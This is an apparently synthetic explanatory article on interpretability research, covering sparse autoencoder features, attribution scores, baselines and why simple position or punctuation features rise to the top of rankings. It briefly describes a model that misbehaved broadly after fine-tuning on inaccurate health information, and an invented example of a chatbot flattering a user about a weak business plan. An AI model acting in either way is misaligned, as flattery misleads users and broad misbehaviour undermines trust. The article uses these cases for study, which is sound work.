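# Low-level features at the top of interpretability rankings

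## Ranked lists of features and which features count as boring

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what happens inside a neural network as it produces an output. Much of this work uses ranked lists. A researcher picks something the model did, scores many internal components by how much each contributed to it, sorts them by score, and bases the explanation on those at the top.

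The top entries in a ranked list of features often concern commas, word positions or the edge of a picture. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of a language model made by Anthropic, noted that the features most active on a text often relate to syntax, punctuation or particular words, rather than to the concept the researchers were looking for. Whether a researcher may skip such entries depends on what they are and why they seem unimportant.

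### Activations, neurons and features

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines models whose activation vectors range from 512 to 8,192 numbers in length.

A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activity is a single number. Although neurons are the obvious units to study, they often make poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

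One likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, suppose two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, and three features are arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart, with one pointing right. The network can read each feature without error when it appears alone. If two appear at once, each reading falls to half its proper size, so the scheme only works when features are rarely active together. The horizontal neuron takes part in all three features, so anyone who looked at it alone would see a confusing mix of them.

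A neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token, and a model with one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that kind correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires for two kinds because its loss is lower.

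Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons. A feature is a direction or single unit in a model's activations that responds to some property of the input, which can be anything from a bug in a program to the third place in a list. The definition includes single units because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some neurons work perfectly well as features.

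### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions, researchers commonly train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

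The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and offsets, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Training brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ while keeping most features at zero on each token. To keep them at zero, Templeton and colleagues penalized total activity, while Delisle and Tan mostly used a design that keeps only the 64 strongest features per token. The full set of features is called the dictionary. The three dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* have about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

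This training rewards a feature for lowering the reconstruction error, whether or not people find the feature interesting. A direction for a word's position lowers that error in the same way as a direction for deception does.

Some papers call the SAE's components latents. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) distinguishes latents from features, because a component of the SAE ideally matches a feature of the model but may not. Many others, including Templeton and colleagues, use "feature" for both.

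### From a behaviour to a list

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, carried out the whole workflow. They started with a language model that had been trained further on inaccurate health information and, as a result, misbehaved much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one bad and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They scored the features in one of their typical dictionaries, which had about two million, kept the 100 with the highest scores and looked up the words closest to each. Then they changed the activity of each feature in turn, sampled new answers and had another language model grade them.

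The score can simply be how active a feature is, but activity alone does not show that the feature affected the output. Ablation tests this by replacing the feature's activity with a baseline value and measuring how the output changes. Delisle and Tan use zero as the baseline and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the feature's average activity over many prompts. Ablation needs a separate run of the model for each feature, which is too slow for two million features, so most rankings use attribution instead. Attribution estimates how much a feature's activity on given inputs contributed to a given output by multiplying that activity, or its distance from the baseline, by the output's sensitivity to it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the basic version, in which researchers sort features by activation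 times gradient and then inspect the highest-ranked ones. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to draw up a shortlist and ablation to check it.

In the last step of the workflow, the researcher steers the feature, raising or lowering its activity while the model runs to see what it causes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a steering coefficient of zero to leave the model unchanged, a positive one to strengthen the feature and a negative one to suppress it. A feature can have an effect when steered without having affected the original answer, because steering can activate a feature that was inactive at the time.

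Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature after reading the passages where the feature is most active. These labels can make a feature for an exact token look like one for a topic, which matters for any ranking. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin", because it tracks the letters "coff". Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that an older labelling method called "citation numbers", although it predicted that the next token would be an 8. In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat SAEs and attribution as ways to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

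The list below is an invented example. The behaviour is a chatbot's flattery of a user who has shown it a weak business plan.

| Rank | Label | Attribution score | Share of tokens where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance from the start of the text | 0.42 | 60% |
| 2 | full stop at the end of a sentence | 0.31 | 5% |
| 3 | first word of a sentence | 0.24 | 5% |
| 4 | praise and compliments | 0.19 | 0.1% |
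| 5 | comma after an opening phrase | 0.12 | 1% |

Real dictionaries contain entries of this sort. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one feature for the ends of sentences and another for their beginnings. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists a feature of the language model GPT-2 labelled "punctuation marks or periods at the end of sentences". Browsing tools show similar columns. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that lets users sort and filter features and shows each feature's activation rate beside it.

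### Four reasons for calling a feature boring

A researcher reading down that table to the praise feature will probably call the first three rows boring. "Boring" covers four separate complaints, only some of which are about the feature.

The feature may be low-level, meaning that the model can work out the property from the input with little computation. Examples are which token this is, where it stands in the text, and whether a patch of an image is red. A simple rule applied to the raw input should then predict the feature's activity fairly well. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for position features this way in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They counted a candidate direction as a position feature if its strength had a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. A feature found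 in a late layer can still be low-level, since later layers can carry an early result forward.

A feature may also be active nearly everywhere. Activation density is the share of inputs or tokens on which a feature is active. Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.064 percent, roughly one token in 1,560, for a feature about filters. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense when it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Such features are often called "always-active", though a feature at 12 percent is inactive most of the time. The 10 percent threshold is a convention, and the test set in *ContextBench* (2025) excludes any feature active on more than 2 percent.

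Another complaint is that the feature is not specific to the behaviour. If the full-stop feature pushes the chatbot equally towards flattering and candid answers, it cannot explain why the chatbot flattered. Specificity depends on the comparison, and the same feature might be useful to someone who wants to know why the answers are so long. High-level features can also lack specificity. In a medical chatbot, a feature for medicine could score well on both correct and incorrect answers.

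A feature can also seem boring because the researcher expected it. If someone asks a model for the capital of France, a feature for France near the top of the list is no surprise. This feature is not low-level, is rare in ordinary text, and is directly relevant to the question, so it is boring only to someone hoping to learn something new. Someone who doubts the ranking method might find it reassuring.

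A feature can easily fit some of the four complaints and not others. Sun and colleagues describe always-active features that seem to follow whatever idea is current in a passage, such as casinos in one text and healthcare in another, which no rule about position or spelling would predict. The "coff" feature is low-level but rarely active, because it responds to a rare string of letters. A filter that removes features with high activation density would therefore discard the features that follow ideas and keep the "coff" feature.

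### Removing, discounting and reporting

Removing features means taking them off the list before reading it. Unlike ablation, this leaves the model unchanged. Some removal is automatic. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) masks every feature above a chosen activation density, then picks the strongest of those left. Features can also be removed by hand. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a project to make language models less toxic, the researchers gathered the features most active on a string of profanities, read their automatic labels and discarded those that seemed irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer for each way of gathering them. Delisle and Tan offer a geometric rule, which excludes features whose directions align even slightly with the direction along which the model's activations vary most.

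These rules address different problems. A density mask filters features only by how often they are active. A check by hand can in principle catch all four kinds of boring feature, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into the results. Delisle and Tan object to the features excluded by the geometric rule because they tend to change from one training run of the SAE to the next, which has little to do with whether they are boring.

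Discounting keeps every feature but subtracts what it would have scored anyway. The usual form is contrastive attribution, the difference between a feature's attribution for an output that shows the behaviour and for one that does not. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected their answers in pairs for this purpose. Suppose that in the flattery example the position feature scores 0.42 for the flattering answer and 0.41 for a candid answer to the same user, while the praise feature scores 0.19 and 0.02. The differences are 0.01 and 0.17, so praise now ranks far above position. Templeton and colleagues used a related but cruder method, dropping features that were also active on "negative" prompts without the concept. Discounting only corrects for features that are not specific to the behaviour. If the flattering answers were full of exclamation marks, a feature for exclamation marks could keep a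 high score, which would be appropriate if the question is how the two answers differ.

Reporting the feature means leaving it at its rank and including it in the account of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues argue that always-active features should be taken seriously because many of them have identifiable functions in the model. A report on the table would start with how far into the text the chatbot was and where its sentences ended before turning to the praise feature, which is less interesting to read than an account of praise alone. A researcher can also print the raw ranking next to the discounted one, so that readers can see which features the subtraction pushed down.

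## How attribution scores are computed and how common features reach the top

Whether a position feature belongs at the top of a raw ranking depends on what the score measures. Dupre la Tour and Mossing write out the standard score in full, and almost every choice in it can raise or lower the rank of common features.

### From ablation to a formula

The derivation starts with a prompt and the model's answer. The loss $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, so a lower loss means a more likely answer. At a middle layer, the model has an activation vector $a_t$ for each token $t$ of the prompt. Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, which we can take to have length 1. Dupre la Tour and Mossing measure the feature's activity by the dot product $a_t \cdot d_i$, which is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. This simplification leaves out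 the SAE's encoder, so every feature has some value on every token, even where the encoder would set it to zero.

Ablation replaces that value with $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. The resulting change in loss is

$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L(\text{feature at its average}) - L(\text{feature at its actual value})$$

A positive change means that replacing the feature's actual value with its average made the answer less likely, so the actual value had been helping to produce the answer.

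Researchers estimate the change in the loss from the gradient so that they don't have to run the model again for every feature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes how a single backward pass gives the estimates for all components. A backward pass works back through the network from the loss to compute the gradient $g_t$, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in $a_t$. Along the direction of feature $i$, that rate is $g_t \cdot d_i$.

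If the rate were constant, the change in loss would simply be the rate times the distance moved. Ablation moves the feature by $-(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i$, so

$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

The attribution score of feature $i$ at token $t$ is the feature's activation minus its average, multiplied by the negative of the loss gradient along the feature. For example, if each extra unit of a feature lowers the loss by 0.1, the gradient is −0.1. If the feature is 8 units above its average, its score is 8 × 0.1 = +0.8.

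### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the loss changes along a straight line between the feature's actual value and its baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it does poorly when the gradient changes over that range, as it does on the flat part of an S-shaped curve. Suppose the probability of a word follows such a curve (the logistic function) and rises from 0.5 to 0.998 as a feature's activity goes from 0 to 6. Removing the feature would lower the probability by 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015, about a thirtieth of the actual effect.

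Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, can saturate in real models. When it puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes have almost no effect on it. *AtP* (2024) found many components with large true effects but low gradient scores, especially among the parts that decide where attention goes. A weak feature whose effect is linear still gets an accurate score, so saturation can rank a feature with a small effect on every token above one with a decisive effect on a few.

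The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient scores for connections inside a model with the measured effects of intervening on them. The scores accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) instead found estimates that were 10 to 100 times too small on Pythia-70M, a small public language model.

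Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the size of the error. If an intervention changes the activation by $h$, the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\top} H h + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The main term grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance to the baseline quadruples it. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, after the component under study. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two had almost no correlation. Looking at a component by itself is therefore no help in telling whether its score is sound. They suggest dividing the main error term by the estimate and distrusting scores for which the ratio is near 1.

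Gradients have another problem when used to map how features in one layer affect features in the next. Many SAEs keep only a fixed number of features per token, so a tiny change can make a feature just below the cutoff jump from zero to a sizeable value, which the gradient doesn't capture. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero in five public pairs of SAEs and found that this changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Predicting the new scores and then selecting again cut the typical error on one pair from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But when Li put these better predictions back into the model, they were worse at predicting its choice between singular and plural verbs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score avoids the cutoff problem because it goes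 directly from the activation vector to the loss.

The gradient estimate of a feature's effect usually has the right sign. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single features in four language models. When the ablation changed the output, the estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. But when they steered features to five times their highest observed activity, the estimate was off by more than half for most features.

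### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a path from the baseline to the actual value. Write $z$ for the feature's actual value, $\bar{z}$ for its baseline and $L'$ for the rate at which the loss changes with the feature. Then

$$\Delta L = -(z - \bar{z}) \int_0^1 L'\big(\bar{z} + \alpha\,(z - \bar{z})\big)\, d\alpha$$

This is exact, because adding up a slope along a path gives the total rise or fall. In practice, researchers measure the slope at only a handful of points. In the S-shaped example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of ten equal steps and multiplying by 6 gives 0.498, which matches the true change to three decimal places. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the method to SAE features with ten points and a baseline of zero. Researchers have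 also used it on a hidden layer of an agent that plays the video game CoinRun.

The result equals the ablation effect only if one feature moves along the path while the others stay at their actual values. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does it this way, one component at a time, and recommends it over the plain gradient score. But computing ten gradients per component takes more compute than ablating each one. Moving all the features along the path together takes less, because the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features. The scores then add up to the total change between the two ends of the path, but a single feature's score may differ from the effect of ablating it alone.

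Even the faster method can take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimate. Their alternative adds the main error term back to the estimate and takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues instead replaced the network's nonlinear parts with linear substitutes when computing gradients. Their method needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients, and found better sets of components in almost all their tests.

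These repairs don't determine which baseline to use. Integrated gradients can very accurately estimate the effect of changing a feature's activation from zero to its observed value, even when zero is the wrong baseline.

### How the baseline reverses a ranking

Suppose a researcher compares a position feature and a topic feature on a 100-token prompt. The position feature has a value of 5 on every token and averages 4.8 over the dataset. Each unit of it lowers the loss by 0.01. The topic feature has a value of 8 on three tokens and zero on the rest, and averages 0.02 over the dataset. Each unit of it lowers the loss by 0.1 on those three tokens and has no effect elsewhere.

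With a baseline of zero, the totals are

- position: 100 × 5 × 0.01 = 5.0
- topic: 3 × 8 × 0.1 = 2.4

With the dataset average as the baseline, they are

- position: 100 × (5 − 4.8) × 0.01 = 0.2
- topic: 3 × (8 − 0.02) × 0.1 ≈ 2.4

Changing the baseline from zero to the feature's average activation takes the position feature from twice the topic feature's score to a twelfth of it, although the model has not changed. The two baselines are nearly the same for a rare feature, because its average is close to zero. An always-active feature has an average far from zero, and a zero baseline counts that whole distance toward its score on every token.

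Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects. The 5.0 is an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the position signal disappeared, and the 0.2 is an estimate of how much it would rise if the signal took its typical value. The average is usually the better baseline for finding what was special about this prompt. Its estimate is probably more accurate too, because it moves the position feature by 0.2 instead of 5. That change is 25 times smaller, so the main error term is 625 times smaller if the curvature is similar. Someone who wants to know what the model needs to work at all might still prefer zero.

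Arora and colleagues found features of this kind when they used a zero baseline to trace which neurons affected the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Twelve neurons appeared in the traces for every dataset, at many token positions. The researchers removed them by hand because they were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task. The zero baseline is probably part of the reason they scored so highly, since with it a neuron's full activity counts toward its score, even when that activity is ordinary.

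The baseline does not always matter this much. *FlyHack* (2026) tested several baselines on a model of the fruit fly's visual system, scoring the connections between its neurons. The most important connections ranked high with every baseline, but the sizes of the scores were much less stable. Scores built to predict the effect of setting a connection to zero had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the measured effect of doing so, but below 0.2 with the measured effect of one other kind of replacement. A connection that matters under every replacement will still rank high when the baseline changes. High scores are more doubtful when they come mostly from the gap between zero and the connection's usual value.

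Using the average as the baseline also removes whatever the baseline data have in common. If a researcher computes the averages for a medical chatbot from medical conversations, a feature for medicine will be near its average on every prompt and score close to zero. It drops out for the same reason as the position feature, even though it is not low-level.

### Attribution, activity, gradient and variance

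Other scores in common use leave out part of the formula. The table applies several of them to the same two features.

| Score | Position feature | Topic feature | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity | 5 | 0.24 | position |
| Highest activity | 5 | 8 | topic |
| Variance of activity over the prompt | 0 | 1.86 | topic |
| Average effect per unit | 0.01 | 0.003 | position |
| Highest effect per unit | 0.01 | 0.1 | topic |
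| Attribution from zero, summed | 5.0 | 2.4 | position |
| Attribution from zero, highest token | 0.05 | 0.8 | topic |
| Attribution from the average, summed | 0.2 | 2.4 | topic |

Rankings based on activity can put a feature with little effect first. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a language model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The feature ranked first by one method, which ranks features by how their activity varies with the model's output, had little effect on the answer. Ablating it barely changed the probability of "Turkish", even though doing so altered the activations four times as much as ablating the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but in a broader test on new prompts, ablating sets of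 features chosen by attribution had larger average effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone finds features that could produce an answer if someone turned them up, even if they were inactive at the time. It therefore suits a search for features to steer with. Attribution also requires the feature to have been active, or at least away from its baseline. The two rankings can differ widely. In a vision model studied in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the feature ranked second by attribution was only 146th by gradient. The output was not very sensitive to this feature, but attribution multiplies the gradient by activity, and the feature's average activity in the relevant part of the image was about 239. This multiplication is one way a large but weakly used signal reaches the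 top.

Variance explained is the share of the variation in a model's activations that an SAE reconstructs. It doesn't measure effects on the output, so a feature can account for a lot of variance without affecting the answer. A single direction can also dominate the measure. Delisle and Tan studied models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

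### Position features that survive an average baseline

The position feature in the example was easy to remove because its value never changed. Real position features change along the text, so a single average over the whole dataset is the wrong baseline at nearly every position, too high at one end of the text and too low at the other.

Suppose the position feature climbs evenly from 0 on the first token to 9.6 on the last, with the same average of 4.8 and the same effect of 0.01 per unit. Its scores then rise from −0.048 to +0.048, and are negative in the first half of the prompt, where the feature is below its average, and positive in the second. The signed scores sum to zero. If the researcher takes absolute values first, they sum to 2.42, which puts the position feature narrowly back above the topic feature.

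Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the signed scores, which is useful for finding features that made the answer more likely. Delisle and Tan sum absolute values in their gradient rankings, which also finds features that work against the answer or that help on some tokens and hurt on others. But a feature that fluctuates around its average on every token also gets a high absolute total, even if it has no overall effect.

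Positive and negative scores cancel in the signed total only if the feature has the same effect throughout the prompt. Suppose the position feature has no effect in the first half of the prompt and an effect of 0.02 per unit in the second, perhaps because the model uses it to decide when to finish. The average effect is still 0.01, but the negative scores are now all zero and the positive ones are twice as large, so the signed total is also 2.42. An average baseline therefore does not remove a position feature from the list, and in this case it should not, because the feature made the answer more likely than its average value would have.

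A baseline that accounts for position would keep features that only track position from scoring high. One option is to take the average separately for each position in the text. In one of their tests, Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another from the same range of positions, such as tokens 8 to 15 or 16 to 31. A feature that only tracks position would hardly change, so it would score close to zero. Another option is to take the baseline from a second prompt of the same length. Arora and colleagues did this in their grammar tests with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which differ only in the number of the noun. A feature that only encodes position has the same value in both prompts, so it scores zero.

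### Combining tokens and prompts

A ranking needs one number per feature, so the researcher has to combine each feature's scores from many tokens. For a single prompt, the sum and the average give the same order, because the average is the sum divided by the number of tokens. The highest score on any token can give a different order. With the zero baseline, the position feature ranks higher by sum (5.0 to 2.4) but lower by highest score (0.05 to 0.8). Ranking by highest score favours brief, strong features, but it also picks up features that had one large effect by chance.

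Sums favour common features more as the text gets longer, because a tiny effect on every token eventually adds up to more than a large effect on a few. If the prompt grew to 1,000 tokens and still mentioned the topic three times, the topic feature would stay at 2.4 while the position feature rose from 5.0 to 50. Even with the average baseline, the original position feature, which is 0.2 above its average, would overtake the topic feature at about 1,200 tokens.

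The ranking also depends on whether activity and effect are averaged before or after they are multiplied. Guo and colleagues show that an ablation score, averaged over prompts, has two parts. One is average activity times average sensitivity, and the other is the covariance between activity and sensitivity, which measures whether the feature tends to be active where the model is sensitive to it. For rarely active features, the covariance can be the larger part. The same split applies across tokens. Averaging the topic feature's activity and its effect over the prompt before multiplying them would reduce its total from 2.4 to 0.07, because the averages don't record that the feature is active exactly where it matters. The position feature's total would stay at 5.0. Using averages stored in advance to save computing therefore risks favouring features that are active everywhere.

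Averaging scores over many prompts makes the ranking less noisy, which is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing do it. This works well when all the prompts show the same behaviour, since a feature behind that behaviour should contribute to most of them. With a mixed set of prompts, averaging can push the informative features down the ranking. Suppose there are 50 prompts on 50 topics, and each has its own topic feature that scores 2.4 on that prompt and zero on the others. Each topic feature then averages 0.048. A position feature that scores 0.2 on every prompt averages 0.2 and ranks above all 50 topic features, even though its score on each prompt is only a twelfth of the topic feature's.

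### What a high score shows about cause

A high attribution score estimates the effect of replacing a feature's value with a particular baseline on particular prompts. It gives evidence about cause that the feature's activity does not, because it uses the model's actual sensitivity to the feature. Guo and colleagues note that it is a broader question whether the feature is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or is necessary or sufficient for it.

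A feature can be relevant even if its score is low. For example, if two features each push the model 6 units towards the same word, the S-shaped curve described earlier puts that word's probability at almost exactly 1. Ablating either feature lowers the probability only to 0.998, so both get scores near zero, but ablating both lowers it to 0.5. A ranking of single features would therefore place both near the bottom, even though together they determined the answer.

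A high score can also reflect the SAE instead of the model. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points, then ranked each SAE's features by the damage done when they set a feature to zero. About 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Features the model depends on should recur across runs more often than random ones, but the top-ranked features recurred less often.

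Delisle and Tan propose that this happens because an SAE can rebuild a dominant direction in many ways. It can use one feature that points along the direction, or two that lean away from it on opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. Ablating only one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. If each leans 80 degrees away, ablating one produces a squared error about 8 times as large as ablating both. To test this explanation, they removed only the parts of the top features that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage, so most of the features' apparent importance came from disrupting the cancellation.

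Changing the baseline does not reliably fix this. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run was 5.5 percent with a zero baseline, 4 percent with an average baseline and 7 percent with integrated gradients. It rose to 83 percent when Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another active value of the same feature, which leaves both halves of a pair in place. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the share to only 27.5 percent. Training a second SAE and checking that the top features reappear is a fairly direct test, but it takes a lot of compute for large dictionaries.

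Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on answers the model produced, not on text from a person or another model. The formula works on any text, but if the model didn't write the text, the score estimates what would have made the model more likely to write something it did not write.

Even a sound score does not show that a feature is specific to the behaviour, because the formula uses the loss on only one answer.

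## Why networks represent simple features more strongly than complex ones

High activity can raise a feature's attribution score, and networks often represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they use both. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this with small networks on tasks where they knew in advance which features mattered.

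In most earlier tests, a simple feature and a complex one both predicted the same label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such test by Shah and colleagues, in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions.

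Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the corrections to its predictions. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to state and half a bit per example to correct, while a complex rule takes 100 bits to state and a tenth of a bit per example to correct. The complex rule gives a shorter total only after 225 examples. With the digits and photographs, the complex rule never gives a shorter total because it predicts no better than the simple one.

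A ranking that put the digit first in those networks would be correct, since the photograph had no effect. Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition between features by giving each its own output, so the network had to learn both.

### One easy and one hard feature

The inputs were lists of zeros and ones, and the network had a separate output for each of two features. The easy feature was the value of a single bit. The hard feature was the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Knowing three of those bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the fourth can always flip it. The two features were statistically independent, and the rest of the input was noise. In the main runs, the easy bit appeared in four positions so that both features involved four inputs. The results were only slightly less lopsided when it appeared in one.

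By the end of training, the network reported both features perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how strongly its last hidden layer represented each one. (They use "feature" for the property of the input, not for a direction in the network.) Let $\phi$ be the layer's activation vector and $y$ the value of the feature, both measured from their averages. Linear regression finds the vector $w$ for which $wy$ best predicts $\phi$, and the share of variance explained is

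$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|\phi - wy\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\phi\|^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 0.5 means that the feature's value accounts for half the variation in the layer's activity. The researchers fitted $w$ on one set of inputs and calculated $R^2$ on another.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. Yet the last step in computing both was a linear readout from this layer.

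The gap is visible in the layer's principal components, which are directions ordered by how much variance lies along each. The inputs formed two clusters when plotted on the first two components, and these clusters matched the easy feature, with little trace of the hard one. The hard feature appeared on the third component. Each additional easy feature moved it down one component, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth.

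Looking at single units instead did not help much, because most of the layer's 64 units responded mainly to the easy feature, including most of those that carried information about the hard one. The easy feature also kept gaining variance long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. A feature's strength can therefore grow without any improvement in the output that depends on it.

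### Learning order and multiple encodings

The easy feature might dominate because the network learns it first. A linear classifier can read it with at least 98 percent accuracy even from an untrained network. Larger models also learn simple patterns early. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that a language model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then pairs, then triples.

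To test this explanation, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone until the network had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the network still represented the easy feature more strongly soon after it began training on that feature. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since the network learns it almost immediately.

The rest of the gap has to do with the different ways a network can compute a hard feature, which a single copied bit doesn't have. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, and a regression on the final answer misses much of them.

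The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits. Any function of those bits, including every intermediate result, is a weighted sum of these indicators. This change alone still left a large gap. When they also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard inputs.

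So part of the hard feature's apparent weakness comes from counting only its final answer. Similarly, a complex computation might appear in a ranked list of SAE features as several intermediate features with modest scores, all below one simple feature.

### Prevalence, output position and exceptions

Networks also represent common features more strongly than rare ones. When Lampinen and colleagues included some features in half of the training examples and others in a tenth, the rarer ones explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the network still output all of them perfectly. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* raises the possibility that the apparent bias toward simple patterns is a bias toward frequent ones, because simple patterns are often frequent in real data. Frequency can't fully explain the bias, since the easy and hard features in Lampinen and colleagues'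 main experiment were equally common. Punctuation and position in ordinary text are both simple and common, so both effects probably strengthen their representation.

In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the order of the outputs also affected how much variance a feature explained. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read a string of letters and classify it in eight ways, one after another, in an order that varied between datasets. Features that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance just before the output. Order had little effect in the encoder, the part that reads the input. In another test, with English-like sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there were more nouns to choose from.

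The bias towards simple features is not universal. In one exception, networks trained with Adam, a common optimizer, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one once training had fully converged. The easy feature was still stronger when accuracy on the hard one had reached 90 to 95 percent, and with plain gradient descent it stayed stronger throughout. The transformers trained on letter strings kept their bias with dropout.

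Which feature dominates also depends on the layer. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, dominated just before the output, but nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder.

The clearest reversal came from image classifiers trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Standard convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly even though they learned colour first. When the researchers switched to binary labels and added two irrelevant objects to each picture, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The simplest feature is therefore not necessarily the strongest in a given layer of a given model.

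All of these were small networks trained on synthetic tasks. Fel and colleagues found broadly compatible patterns in a larger image classifier, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

### What the bias does to interpretability methods

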